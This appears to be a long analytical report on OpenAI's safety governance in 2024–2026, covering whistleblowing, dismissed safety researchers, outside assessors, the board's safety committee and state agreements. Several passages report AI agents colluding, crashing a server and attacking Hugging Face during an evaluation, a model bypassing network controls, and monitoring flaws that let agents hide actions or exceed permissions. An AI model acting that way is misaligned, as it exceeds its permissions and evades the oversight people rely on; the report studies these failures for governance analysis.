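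Banks also measure losses in money, so a risk officer can show that a trader has exceeded an agreed limit. OpenAI's testers often have to judge whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning sign or a harmless quirk, and an executive can dismiss such a judgement more easily than a number. This makes independence more valuable for safety testers than for risk officers, but it also makes it harder to tell whether an independent team is right to object or is too cautious.

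Access to information, however, is a reason to merge safety staff into research. A bank's risk officer can find much of what they need in the bank's records, but safety staff at an AI developer may need to run an unreleased model and talk to the people who trained it. If a separate team gets its information late, its independence won't help much. So I think the argument for merging is stronger at AI developers than at banks, at least for staff who design safeguards.

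The studies of banks also leave out most of the harm that worries safety researchers. Share prices reflect losses to a bank's owners, while a dangerous AI model could mainly hurt people who own no part of the company. Even the owners may not reward caution in ordinary times. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with stronger risk management had higher share returns in the crisis but not in other years. So an AI developer's executives would have to pay for independent testers every year for a benefit that might appear only in a rare disaster.

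NASA's three keys would also need changes to work at an AI developer. A shuttle is most dangerous once it leaves the ground, so a veto over launches covers most of the risk. An AI model can cause harm before its release, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. An independent safety office would therefore need some power over training, testing and internal use as well as release.

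OpenAI's training delays in August 2026, a few weeks after the merger, don't support the fear that Glaese would always favour research, but the attack had just made caution much easier to defend. At NASA, more than six years passed between the 1996 contract and the Columbia accident, and the first review found nothing wrong. If the merger weakens independent judgement at OpenAI, the effect may well not show for a long time, particularly if Glaese and Jain are good at their jobs and the problem appears only under their successors.

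## How safety staff raise concerns and work with outside investigators

An OpenAI employee whose manager drops a safety concern can take it to someone else inside or outside the company. People further from the manager are usually more independent, but they know less about OpenAI's models, and telling them anything specific is riskier for the employee.

| Route | What the recipient can do | What can close the route |
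|---|---|---|
| Manager | Change a test or training plan, or pass the concern up | The manager has a launch date to meet and decides on the employee's promotion |
| Safety Advisory Group | Recommend more tests, safeguards or a delay | Executives appoint its members and can overrule it |
| Safety and Security Committee | Demand reports and review decisions | Executives may punish an employee for going over their heads |
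| Third-party assessor | Investigate and publish findings | Confidentiality rules, lists of approved contacts, redactions |
| Regulator | Investigate and, if someone broke the law, penalise | The danger may be legal, or the law may not protect the employee |
| Press | Create public pressure | Confidentiality agreements, fear of dismissal and, until May 2024, the possible loss of shares |

The routes partly depend on each other. An assessor who can't talk to staff may not know which records to request, and a board committee that hears only from executives may not see a need to request records at all.

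### Aschenbrenner's dismissal and the 2024 exit agreements

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its superalignment team, over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

He gave a longer account that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets, and he sent it to some board members after a security incident. He said that OpenAI gave him a formal warning for sending it and later told him that the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI told the New York Times that his concerns had not led to his departure. If his account is right, the company punished him for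 raising a concern internally, with its own board.

OpenAI also discouraged people from speaking after they left. Its exit agreements barred them for life from criticising the company, and anyone who refused to sign could lose vested shares. Vox reported on 17 May 2024 that former staff could not acknowledge the agreement's existence. Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million by refusing to sign, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch's *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026).

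An employee's refusal and the Vox report led OpenAI to change its exit terms. On 23 May, six days after the report, the company told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares. It also removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released people who had already signed, unless the company had also promised not to criticise them.

But confidentiality agreements still applied. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that these agreements kept them from voicing concerns and that ordinary whistleblower laws were little help, since such laws protect people who report illegal acts and the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

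### Legal protection by late 2026

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, partly fills that gap. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if no one has broken the law. To be protected, they must report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

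The act doesn't list outside assessors or journalists, so this part would not protect a researcher who told METR about a real danger. Lawmakers also narrowed eligibility and weakened some safeguards in late amendments, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025).

Whistleblower protection under the EU's AI Act was scheduled to begin in August 2026. It comes from the EU's general whistleblower rules, which can also protect someone who goes public, for example after the authorities have failed to act on reports.

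The United States still had no federal law specifically for AI whistleblowers in early November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Senator Chuck Grassley had introduced a bill in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026. It would protect current staff, former employees and contractors who report breaches of federal law or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety.

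Even with good legal protection, it can be hard for employees to prove that they were dismissed for raising concerns. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said it had dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Under California's act, once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. But it is hard for the employee to show that the report contributed if nobody wrote down the reasons for the dismissal.

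### What the three dismissed researchers did

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni on 1 October 2026. A week later they posted an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. The letter describes their jobs. Wang co-led the programme that writes safety cases. Balesni, a founding member of the assessor Apollo Research, tested models for misalignment. Korbak had co-written OpenAI's safety strategy and was the company's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni also took part in that investigation.

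Korbak and Balesni worked on monitorability, which is how well people can tell what a model is doing by reading its written reasoning. Korbak had investigated why monitorability had fallen in Astra-class models. Before joining OpenAI, he and Balesni led a 2025 paper arguing that developers should preserve this written reasoning, and Wang was a co-author.

A company that gives up a more powerful but less readable design may lose ground to a rival that adopts it. Preserving monitorability therefore probably requires an agreement between companies, which someone has to discuss with outsiders. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes one attempt. In the summer of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid these less readable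 designs. Balesni posted it in an OpenAI chat channel whose members included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal, and Balesni discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says he also gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to speak with Greenblatt.

Greenblatt was also connected to OpenAI through METR, which hired him as a contractor to help analyse the records of the Hugging Face attack. The scope of that investigation caused friction inside OpenAI. Glaese wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak argued that METR wouldn't get enough access. Korbak communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

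### The leak inquiry and the grounds for dismissal

On 1 September The Information reported that Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak within weeks, and its security staff asked several employees, including the three, to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators identified Greenblatt as the suspected leaker.

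They found that some of the three had set their Signal messages to him to disappear. A week later OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. on the same day and dismissed them.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, through "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing |
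| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety organisations, which implied that he had leaked secrets | He removed sensitive details, checked with his managers and never shared company secrets |
| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | She had the access for recruiting, asked IT to remove it, opened one sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |

OpenAI said publicly that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told NPR that each had done so more than once and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that the company also alleged a "pattern of misconduct" without giving details.

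An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved Signal but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. She said Wang's access to the inbox was not itself a problem. OpenAI hasn't said whether it objects to something Wang did with that access or to something else.

### What remains unproven

The three say they were not The Information's source. They add that the article damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits, which would have been a good reason not to leak. Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, also denies leaking anything confidential. Nobody has publicly shown that any of these denials is false.

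The dispute is harder to settle because the messages were set to disappear, so OpenAI can't read what the researchers sent and the researchers can't use the messages to clear themselves. Korbak calls the setting a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. That is plausible, but the setting is less obviously appropriate for an official investigation, where someone may later need the record. OpenAI also had good reason to worry about security. The Free Press Journal reports that police had arrested a man only weeks earlier for allegedly bugging the company's meeting rooms.

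The two sides also disagree about whether the policies were clear. Both could be partly right if OpenAI had a clear general rule against sharing secrets but no settled rule for how its technical contact should talk to an investigator it had invited. Korbak and colleagues mention rumours about a board-level memo that someone had shared, and say OpenAI never raised this with them.

The strongest claim against OpenAI is that it wanted to remove outspoken safety researchers and used the leak inquiry as a pretext. How it treated the other employees it questioned would be good evidence. The claim would be much more credible if OpenAI kept people who had used Signal in the same way but had not campaigned on safety, and less credible if it also dismissed or disciplined people who had not campaigned.

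Balesni first said that OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety before its near-term interests. He later wrote that part of him hoped it was only a badly run investigation, mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep.

In response to the letter, an unnamed research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations to admit outside auditors, preserve monitorability and protect open discussion with outside researchers. As thezvi points out, OpenAI would say this whether or not it meant it.

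The same commentary compares the case with Aschenbrenner's. He said that OpenAI had told him exactly what it fired him for, and this made the company look worse. OpenAI may have learned to say less, though that is speculation. A vague explanation is easier to defend in public, but it leaves other employees guessing which conversations are safe.

### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson resigned in early October over OpenAI's culture, not the dismissals. According to The Indian Express, he had spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports (system cards) for 12 launches of its most advanced models.

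He published his reasons in the Atlantic under the title *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. He argued that the company relied too much on releasing systems and then strengthening safeguards when problems appeared. According to Mint, he attributed this to the "unimpeded optimism" of people who had succeeded through extreme confidence and believed they could solve problems as they arose.

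Robinson wanted AI companies to use the safety expertise of other fields and to apply safeguards more like those in nuclear power and aviation. He also wanted new science to show, before anyone builds much more capable models, that they will make safe choices when nobody is watching.

The comparison with aviation has a weakness, because aircraft engineers learned many of their rules from crashes. Robinson would presumably answer that an AI developer may not be able to risk the equivalent crashes. His demand for new science also suggests he thinks existing methods aren't enough.

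In the passages the newspapers quote, he complains about unwritten habits and doesn't accuse OpenAI of breaking a rule or falsifying a system card. An auditor would find such habits much harder to check than a missing test. His complaint deserves some weight because he had helped to write the rules and still thought the company wasn't being careful enough. But his judgement was general, and readers can't see which launches or decisions led him to it.

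OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Its pauses in 2026 support this claim. But the broadest pause came after a model got past network controls, so it also fits Robinson's description of a company that fixes problems after they appear. The restrictions on Astra before its release support OpenAI's claim better, because the company acted on test results and not only on an accident.

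### What OpenAI lets outside assessors see

Outside organisations have tested OpenAI's models before release since GPT-4, according to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists at least eight assessments of OpenAI models that the nonprofit carried out in partnership with the company between August 2024 and June 2026. The relationship therefore continued after the end of the superalignment team and the departures that followed. METR takes no payment for this work, but it depends on developers for access.

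The Hugging Face investigation went further because OpenAI let outside investigators see internal records of an incident. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the investigators, two METR staff members and one researcher from another nonprofit, had only six days on site. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt described the agents' output as often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

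METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to OpenAI for a separate pilot from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The researchers examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. They could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI staff accompanied them and their company-issued devices never left the building, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

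The evaluators found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. They also found a possible way for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to bypass its security limits and act with all of its user's permissions. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October, after OpenAI had used its right to redact sensitive information. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions, although they had been able to do so in some earlier evaluations. Readers can't tell whether the missing parts would have helped attackers, embarrassed the company or both. Developers had also controlled disclosure in METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which they approved what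 non-public information of theirs METR could disclose.

On 12 September Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems, following a similar pledge by Anthropic. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will examine the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

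The terms differ between the assessors, and the published ones can be compared with those of the summer pilot.

| | METR and Redwood pilot | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | About three weeks | Four months | Six weeks |
| Outside staff | Two | Six | Number not announced; OpenAI approves each |
| Contact with OpenAI staff | Some technical staff | Approved staff; OpenAI must know before substantive talks with others | Approved researchers |
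| What the public gets | A redacted summary | Two reports, possibly redacted | One report, possibly redacted, on released models only |
| Can they say how redactions affected their conclusions? | Could not independently disclose the redactions | Yes | Yes |

According to thezvi, Apollo's evaluators can publish what they learn in conversation only if they have a formal statement from OpenAI or independent proof, although they can say if the company refuses to give a statement. OpenAI can also withhold information for reasons such as security or intellectual property. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

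Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not "employee-like". It will publish which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined. It can also take disputes directly to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive its full, unredacted findings. This is a gain because it gives the committee a source of information that doesn't depend on OpenAI's executives.

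In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that none of the outside assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack. She says conversations with employees help investigators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on an approved list and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It added that no common standard for such assessments exists yet.

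The four assessments also won't check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, thezvi notes. An employee who thinks the company has broken its own rules therefore still has no outside assessor whose job is to investigate.

### Silence among staff and pressure from outside

Dismissals may frighten the employees who stay. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns, and Wang worries that they won't tell auditors what is really happening. This is plausible but second-hand, and both are in a dispute with OpenAI. Before the dismissals, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition for slower AI development. If far fewer signed a similar one now, that would be better evidence of fear, though some might have changed their minds.

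The new rules could add to the effect. If someone who is not on Apollo's approved list contacts its evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. A confident employee might not mind, but a nervous one probably won't make contact at all. The evaluators can publish the requests that OpenAI declined, but they can't count the people who never contacted them.

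Departures and dismissals can also create outside pressure. The 2024 exit agreements are the best example, because OpenAI changed them soon after Kokotajlo's refusal became public. The effect of the 2026 dismissals is less clear. They attracted a lot of attention, and OpenAI signed agreements with assessors six weeks later, but Altman had already made his promise in September.

METR's August report on the Hugging Face attack probably contributed more to that promise. It alarmed people across the industry, including Jacob Coxon, who publicly resigned from Anthropic shortly before the pledges. Korbak had helped make the report possible while OpenAI still employed him. In this case, safety staff seem to have had more influence through a company-approved investigation than through their dismissal.

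The dismissals can't explain all the limits on the new assessments either. During the summer, Glaese had wanted to protect intellectual property. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 22 September OpenAI published principles for assessors that included time to fix problems before publication. Balesni says that in the week he left, auditors were already negotiating over small improvements in access. This order of events favours the executive hypothesis, since OpenAI's leaders were setting limits before they dismissed the three.

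The amount of work that OpenAI allows outsiders to do has risen sharply since October, when it should have fallen if Korbak's role had been essential. Two researchers working for three weeks is about six person-weeks, while six people from Apollo working full-time for four months would be about 100.

However, informal contact may have become harder. In the summer Korbak could write to Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack, but by November no assessor had access to it. The leak inquiry could explain that change just as well as Korbak's absence. In their letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni had asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The company has now published some rules for its embedded assessors, but the three think the new arrangements make it too easy for OpenAI to hide what it doesn't want outsiders to see.

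## What OpenAI's board, oversight committee and legal structure changed

OpenAI's board has more legal power over the company's safety work than any of its safety staff. In November 2023 it used its greatest power, dismissing the chief executive, who was back within five days. Since then a board committee has gained the right to halt releases, and two state attorneys general have included that right in agreements with the company. The committee has asked for a delay at least twice, but OpenAI hasn't said which models were involved.

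### The board and the employees in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. It later created a for-profit company, which the nonprofit's board controlled, to raise money. The directors owed their duty to the mission, not to investors. A majority of them could dismiss the chief executive, and Microsoft, the largest investor, had no vote.

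The board had six members on 17 November 2023. Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley voted to remove Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, who lost his post as chair and resigned from the company the same day.

Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to accept unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return. D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who had removed Altman to keep his seat. In the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, Altman testified that he had gone back at the board's invitation because he "cared about the mission and the people", according to California Insider.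 Musk's lawyer pressed him about his conditions for returning, which included replacing the original board.

WilmerHale, a law firm that investigated for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion, so the employees had undone a lawful decision. This is the closest OpenAI has come to Fishman's example of the Shah's bureaucrats, although OpenAI's staff were trying to bring Altman back. OpenAI could not have replaced 700 people within weeks, and Microsoft's offer to hire them made their threat to quit believable.

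The letter doesn't show that safety staff have the same power. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence, or roughly 4% of the workforce. More than 700 others could have signed without them, and ChatGPT would have kept running if only those 30 had threatened to leave. About 14 of them left in 2024, and OpenAI kept its chief executive and continued releasing products at the same pace.

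The letter also does not show that most employees cared little about safety. Many held shares they expected to sell soon at a high price, and many feared for the company's survival. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI policy researcher, testified that she had understood that Altman's return was the best way for OpenAI "to not disintegrate", according to a trial report that Sarkari Forms reposted. An employee could believe that and still share the directors' doubts about Altman.

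The vote seems to have harmed safety conduct. Because of it, the superalignment team lost the help of Sutskever, who had argued for giving the team computing power, and most of Kahn's sources said its shortage of computing power then got worse.

### The Safety and Security Committee

The board formed its Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, less than two weeks after the superalignment team ended. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, also chaired the committee, and Altman was one of its four directors. The committee did no research and could not take over the old team's experiments, so Fortune's (2024) description of it as a new team with the same charge, led by Altman, is misleading.

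At first the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Altman sat on both, so he helped write advice about his own company's safety and then helped decide whether to accept it. But the committee also had good access to information. OpenAI (2024) named five senior employees as members, including the heads of Preparedness (Aleksander Madry), safety systems (Lilian Weng) and alignment (John Schulman). The committee had 90 days to review the company's safeguards, and before that period ended, OpenAI had moved Madry to other work and Schulman had left for Anthropic.

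OpenAI announced on 16 September 2024, in *An update on our safety & security practices*, that the committee would become an independent body led by Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. Altman left the committee. Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* that it had previously made recommendations but could now supervise safety evaluations and delay launches. With only directors as members, it gained independence from the chief executive but no longer included anyone who ran the tests.

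| From | Members | Power | Publicly known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Four directors, including Altman, and five senior employees; a fifth director, Paul Nakasone, joined in June | Recommend measures to the board | A 90-day review |
| September 2024 | Kolter and three other directors | Oversee testing and delay releases | Two formal requests for delay by May 2026, in this period or the next |
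| October 2025 | The same number, with a chair who is not on the company's own board | Approve safety decisions and halt releases, under agreements with two states | As above |
| September 2026 | Paul Christiano joins | Unchanged | None |

For more than a year, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the committee had ever used its power. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, asked Kolter whether it had halted or changed a release, and Kolter declined to answer because its proceedings were confidential. In May 2026, he testified that the committee had "formally requested a delay of models" twice, and that its requests for more data had delayed launches on many other occasions. He said that nobody at the company had pushed back. Lopatto and Field, who covered the trial, also reported the two formal requests.

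Kolter's testimony that the committee has delayed model releases is the best evidence that formal governance has changed OpenAI's safety conduct, because a delay is an action and he was under oath. But he didn't say which models it delayed, for how long or why. His testimony is consistent with a two-day wait for a missing document or a two-month wait over a dangerous capability. The lack of pushback may mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has asked only for delays they could easily accept.

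In the months after the committee gained its power in September 2024, OpenAI still shortened some tests and released models before their system cards or without one. The committee didn't prevent this, perhaps because it considered the cases and found them harmless, or because it saw testing time and publication as matters for management.

### What the attorneys general obtained

According to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, Altman's removal and return started OpenAI's effort to restructure itself. If so, the board's decision to remove him led the company to try to reduce the board's power. OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business.

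Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, opened a review of the plan in October 2024. Under Delaware law she represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. She worked with Rob Bonta, her counterpart in California, and hired outside lawyers and financial advisers. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits this to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. They had an interest in claiming the credit, but they could have challenged the deal in court, which gave OpenAI a strong reason to listen.

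The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter). Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that the Foundation received a stake of about 26%, then worth $130 billion. The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares that lets it appoint and remove directors.

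On 27 October 2025 the California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. Delaware announced similar terms the next day. The table lists the terms that matter most for safety.

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | What the terms leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | The company's directors may consider only the mission in safety and security matters, not shareholders' profits | How to tell which aim a director had in mind |
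| Approval | A contract gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions | Which actions need approval |
| Halting | The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it | Whether the public hears about it |
| Resources | The company supplies the staff and technology that the nonprofit reasonably needs; the nonprofit's board settles disputes | Any minimum number of staff |
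| Separate directors | Within a year, the committee's chair and one more director sit only on the nonprofit's board | How independent the others must be |
| Reporting | A public report on the mission each year, and quarterly meetings between senior company staff and Bonta's office | What the report says about safety |
| Notice | OpenAI warns California before it changes the committee's authority, the company's mission or who controls it | Changes to safety teams |

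The approval right could matter a great deal because OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows a release to go ahead unless the board reverses the decision. If the contract requires the committee's approval first, a release has to wait for it. OpenAI has not published the contract, so outsiders can't tell which rule applies. At the trial, Kolter spoke of the committee's "final review", which suggests that it examines at least some models before launch.

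Most of these powers already existed. California's memorandum describes the approval right as "consistent with current practice", and Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed the authority his committee already had. The main gain was that the powers became harder to remove. In 2024 OpenAI's board could have voted to take them away from the committee. OpenAI now has to give California advance notice of any material change to them, and the memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing.

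The terms hardly mention safety staff. They don't require OpenAI to keep a safety team, give it a budget or tell either state when it reorganises one, so they required no notice of the July 2026 reorganisation. Bonta's office could have asked about it at a quarterly meeting, but OpenAI didn't have to consult him.

Only two of the Foundation's 11 directors do not also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the deal's first year. They are Kolter and Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI alignment researcher whom the Foundation appointed in September 2026. According to the review, his appointment only just met the requirement. Under California's slightly stricter text, a "current" director would move to the nonprofit's board alone, and Christiano was not a director in October 2025. Delaware requires only two such directors, whoever they are, and a court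 would probably care more about having two separate directors than about the word "current".

Directors who sit on both boards can have a conflict of interest even if they own no shares, because the Foundation funds its largest charitable programme with its OpenAI shares. The company's directors must ignore shareholders' interests in safety decisions, but those decisions can still affect the Foundation's finances. By September 2026 its stake was worth close to $200 billion. If a halted release lowered OpenAI's value by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $2 billion, twice the minimum it had planned to spend in its first year of large-scale grants.

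### What directors can know

Former directors have complained more about what they weren't told than about their legal powers. Shivon Zilis, who sat on the board until 2023, testified that OpenAI released ChatGPT without first telling the board, California Insider reports. McCauley testified that Altman had been dishonest about the launch of GPT-4 Turbo, a model released in November 2023. Musk's lawyer presented a similar claim to David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits, that Altman had released the model without a safety review and falsely said it didn't need one. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct if it had happened, according to Piedmont Exedra. Altman denied in court that he had tried to deceive the board and said he felt bad about the misunderstandings.

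A committee can also lack information even when nobody is withholding it. In May 2026 an OpenAI team noticed that AI agents which were supposed to work separately were exchanging messages, but did not understand what this meant. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations three days later, and the agents then attacked Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign run by members of two advocacy groups, assembled this chronology largely from OpenAI's disclosures. OpenAI's system for reading the agents' written reasoning did not run on these evaluations.

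The campaign asks whether OpenAI had told the committee about the earlier incidents. Nobody has said publicly that it had. But a report to the committee in June might have made little difference, because the staff closest to the agents had judged that the evaluation could continue. A part-time director would have needed a good reason to overrule them, and the most useful evidence was in records that the monitors hadn't read.

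A hypothetical example shows how much a committee depends on staff. Suppose a developer builds ten dangerous models. Its staff detect the danger in 60% of them, 70% of those findings reach the committee intact, and the committee acts on 90% of those. It would stop about four of the ten models. If it acted on every finding, it would still stop only about four. If staff detected 90% of the dangers, it would stop almost six. But if staff detected 90% and the committee acted on just 10% of the findings it received, it would stop fewer than one on average.

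The value of a good committee depends on the staff's work, and vice versa. A developer with excellent testers and a timid board could gain more from a braver board than from another 50 testers. At OpenAI, the events of May to July 2026 suggest that detection was the first weak point.

The committee could reduce this dependence with a small staff of its own. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee has any, although the Foundation has hired people to make grants. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that research and safety were the company's job, and called the nonprofit a grantmaking organisation. Under the California terms, the nonprofit's board could insist on more resources, because its view prevails if it disagrees with the company about what it reasonably needs to pursue the mission. But nine of its 11 members also sit on the company's board.

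Christiano's appointment also helps because he co-developed reinforcement learning from human feedback and has evaluated advanced models for the US government. He can therefore judge whether a test supports the conclusion that staff draw from it, though he can't do much if nobody ran the test. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. Many of OpenAI's most worried researchers had left since 2024, and the board has now given formal power to someone who is well known in the field for similar worries. The government loses some of his help, because he stays on there as an adviser but, according to the OpenAI Foundation, will recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

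OpenAI began rolling out Astra six days before Christiano joined, so he had no part as a director in that decision. Less than three weeks after he joined, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. It is unclear whether his appointment influenced the second decision, because a model had bypassed network controls in between and no one has said publicly what the committee did in either case.

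Safety staff depend on executives' willingness to listen because they have no formal right to stop a release. A committee with the power to halt a launch can help them even if it never uses that power, because an executive tempted to ignore a bad result knows a director may ask for the data. This works only if staff can reach the directors safely. Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of his warning suggests they can't always, and the three researchers dismissed in 2026 wrote their open letter to the committee only after they had left.

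### Toner's argument and enforcement from outside

Toner believes that safety at an AI developer must not rest on trust in one person. In a podcast interview in May 2024, she said Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. She said this left the directors unable to know how well those processes worked or what needed to change. The board had full authority over the chief executive but relied on him for the information it needed to decide when to use that authority.

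Taylor answered that WilmerHale's review had found that concerns about product safety did not lead to Altman's dismissal. That is compatible with Toner's account, because the directors could have had no objection to any product and still have stopped believing the person who told them the products were safe. Her argument doesn't require Altman to be dishonest, since an honest chief executive can be too optimistic and a successor may be less honest.

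OpenAI has since adopted part of her remedy. Altman is no longer on the committee, its chair has a right to everything regularly shared with the company's directors, and outside assessors can now give it findings that executives haven't edited. But in an Economist article that same month, Toner and McCauley went further, arguing that companies' self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit, so governments have to regulate. They cited the departure of senior safety staff as one sign that OpenAI's experiment in governing itself was failing.

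Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, reached a similar conclusion about the 2025 deal. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. This was too strong, since the nonprofit's board had tried to do so in 2023 and Kolter's committee had asked for delays that may already have happened when Weissman spoke. In San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*, Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, said more cautiously that the committee needed greater independence. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode thought the commitments could be "a really big deal" or just words on paper, depending on how seriously the directors took them.

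OpenAI first planned to end the nonprofit's control of the company, but dropped the idea after two officials with legal power over the restructuring became involved. This is good evidence that outside enforcement can work. The officials probably had the most power before they approved the revised deal, when OpenAI needed their agreement to raise money on better terms. Since then, they have had to rely on meetings, notices and the option of going to court.

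Private enforcement has been less successful. Musk's lawsuit sought to undo the restructuring and remove Altman and Brockman. In May 2026 an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. The trial increased transparency more than it changed control, since Kolter gave his answer about delayed models there.

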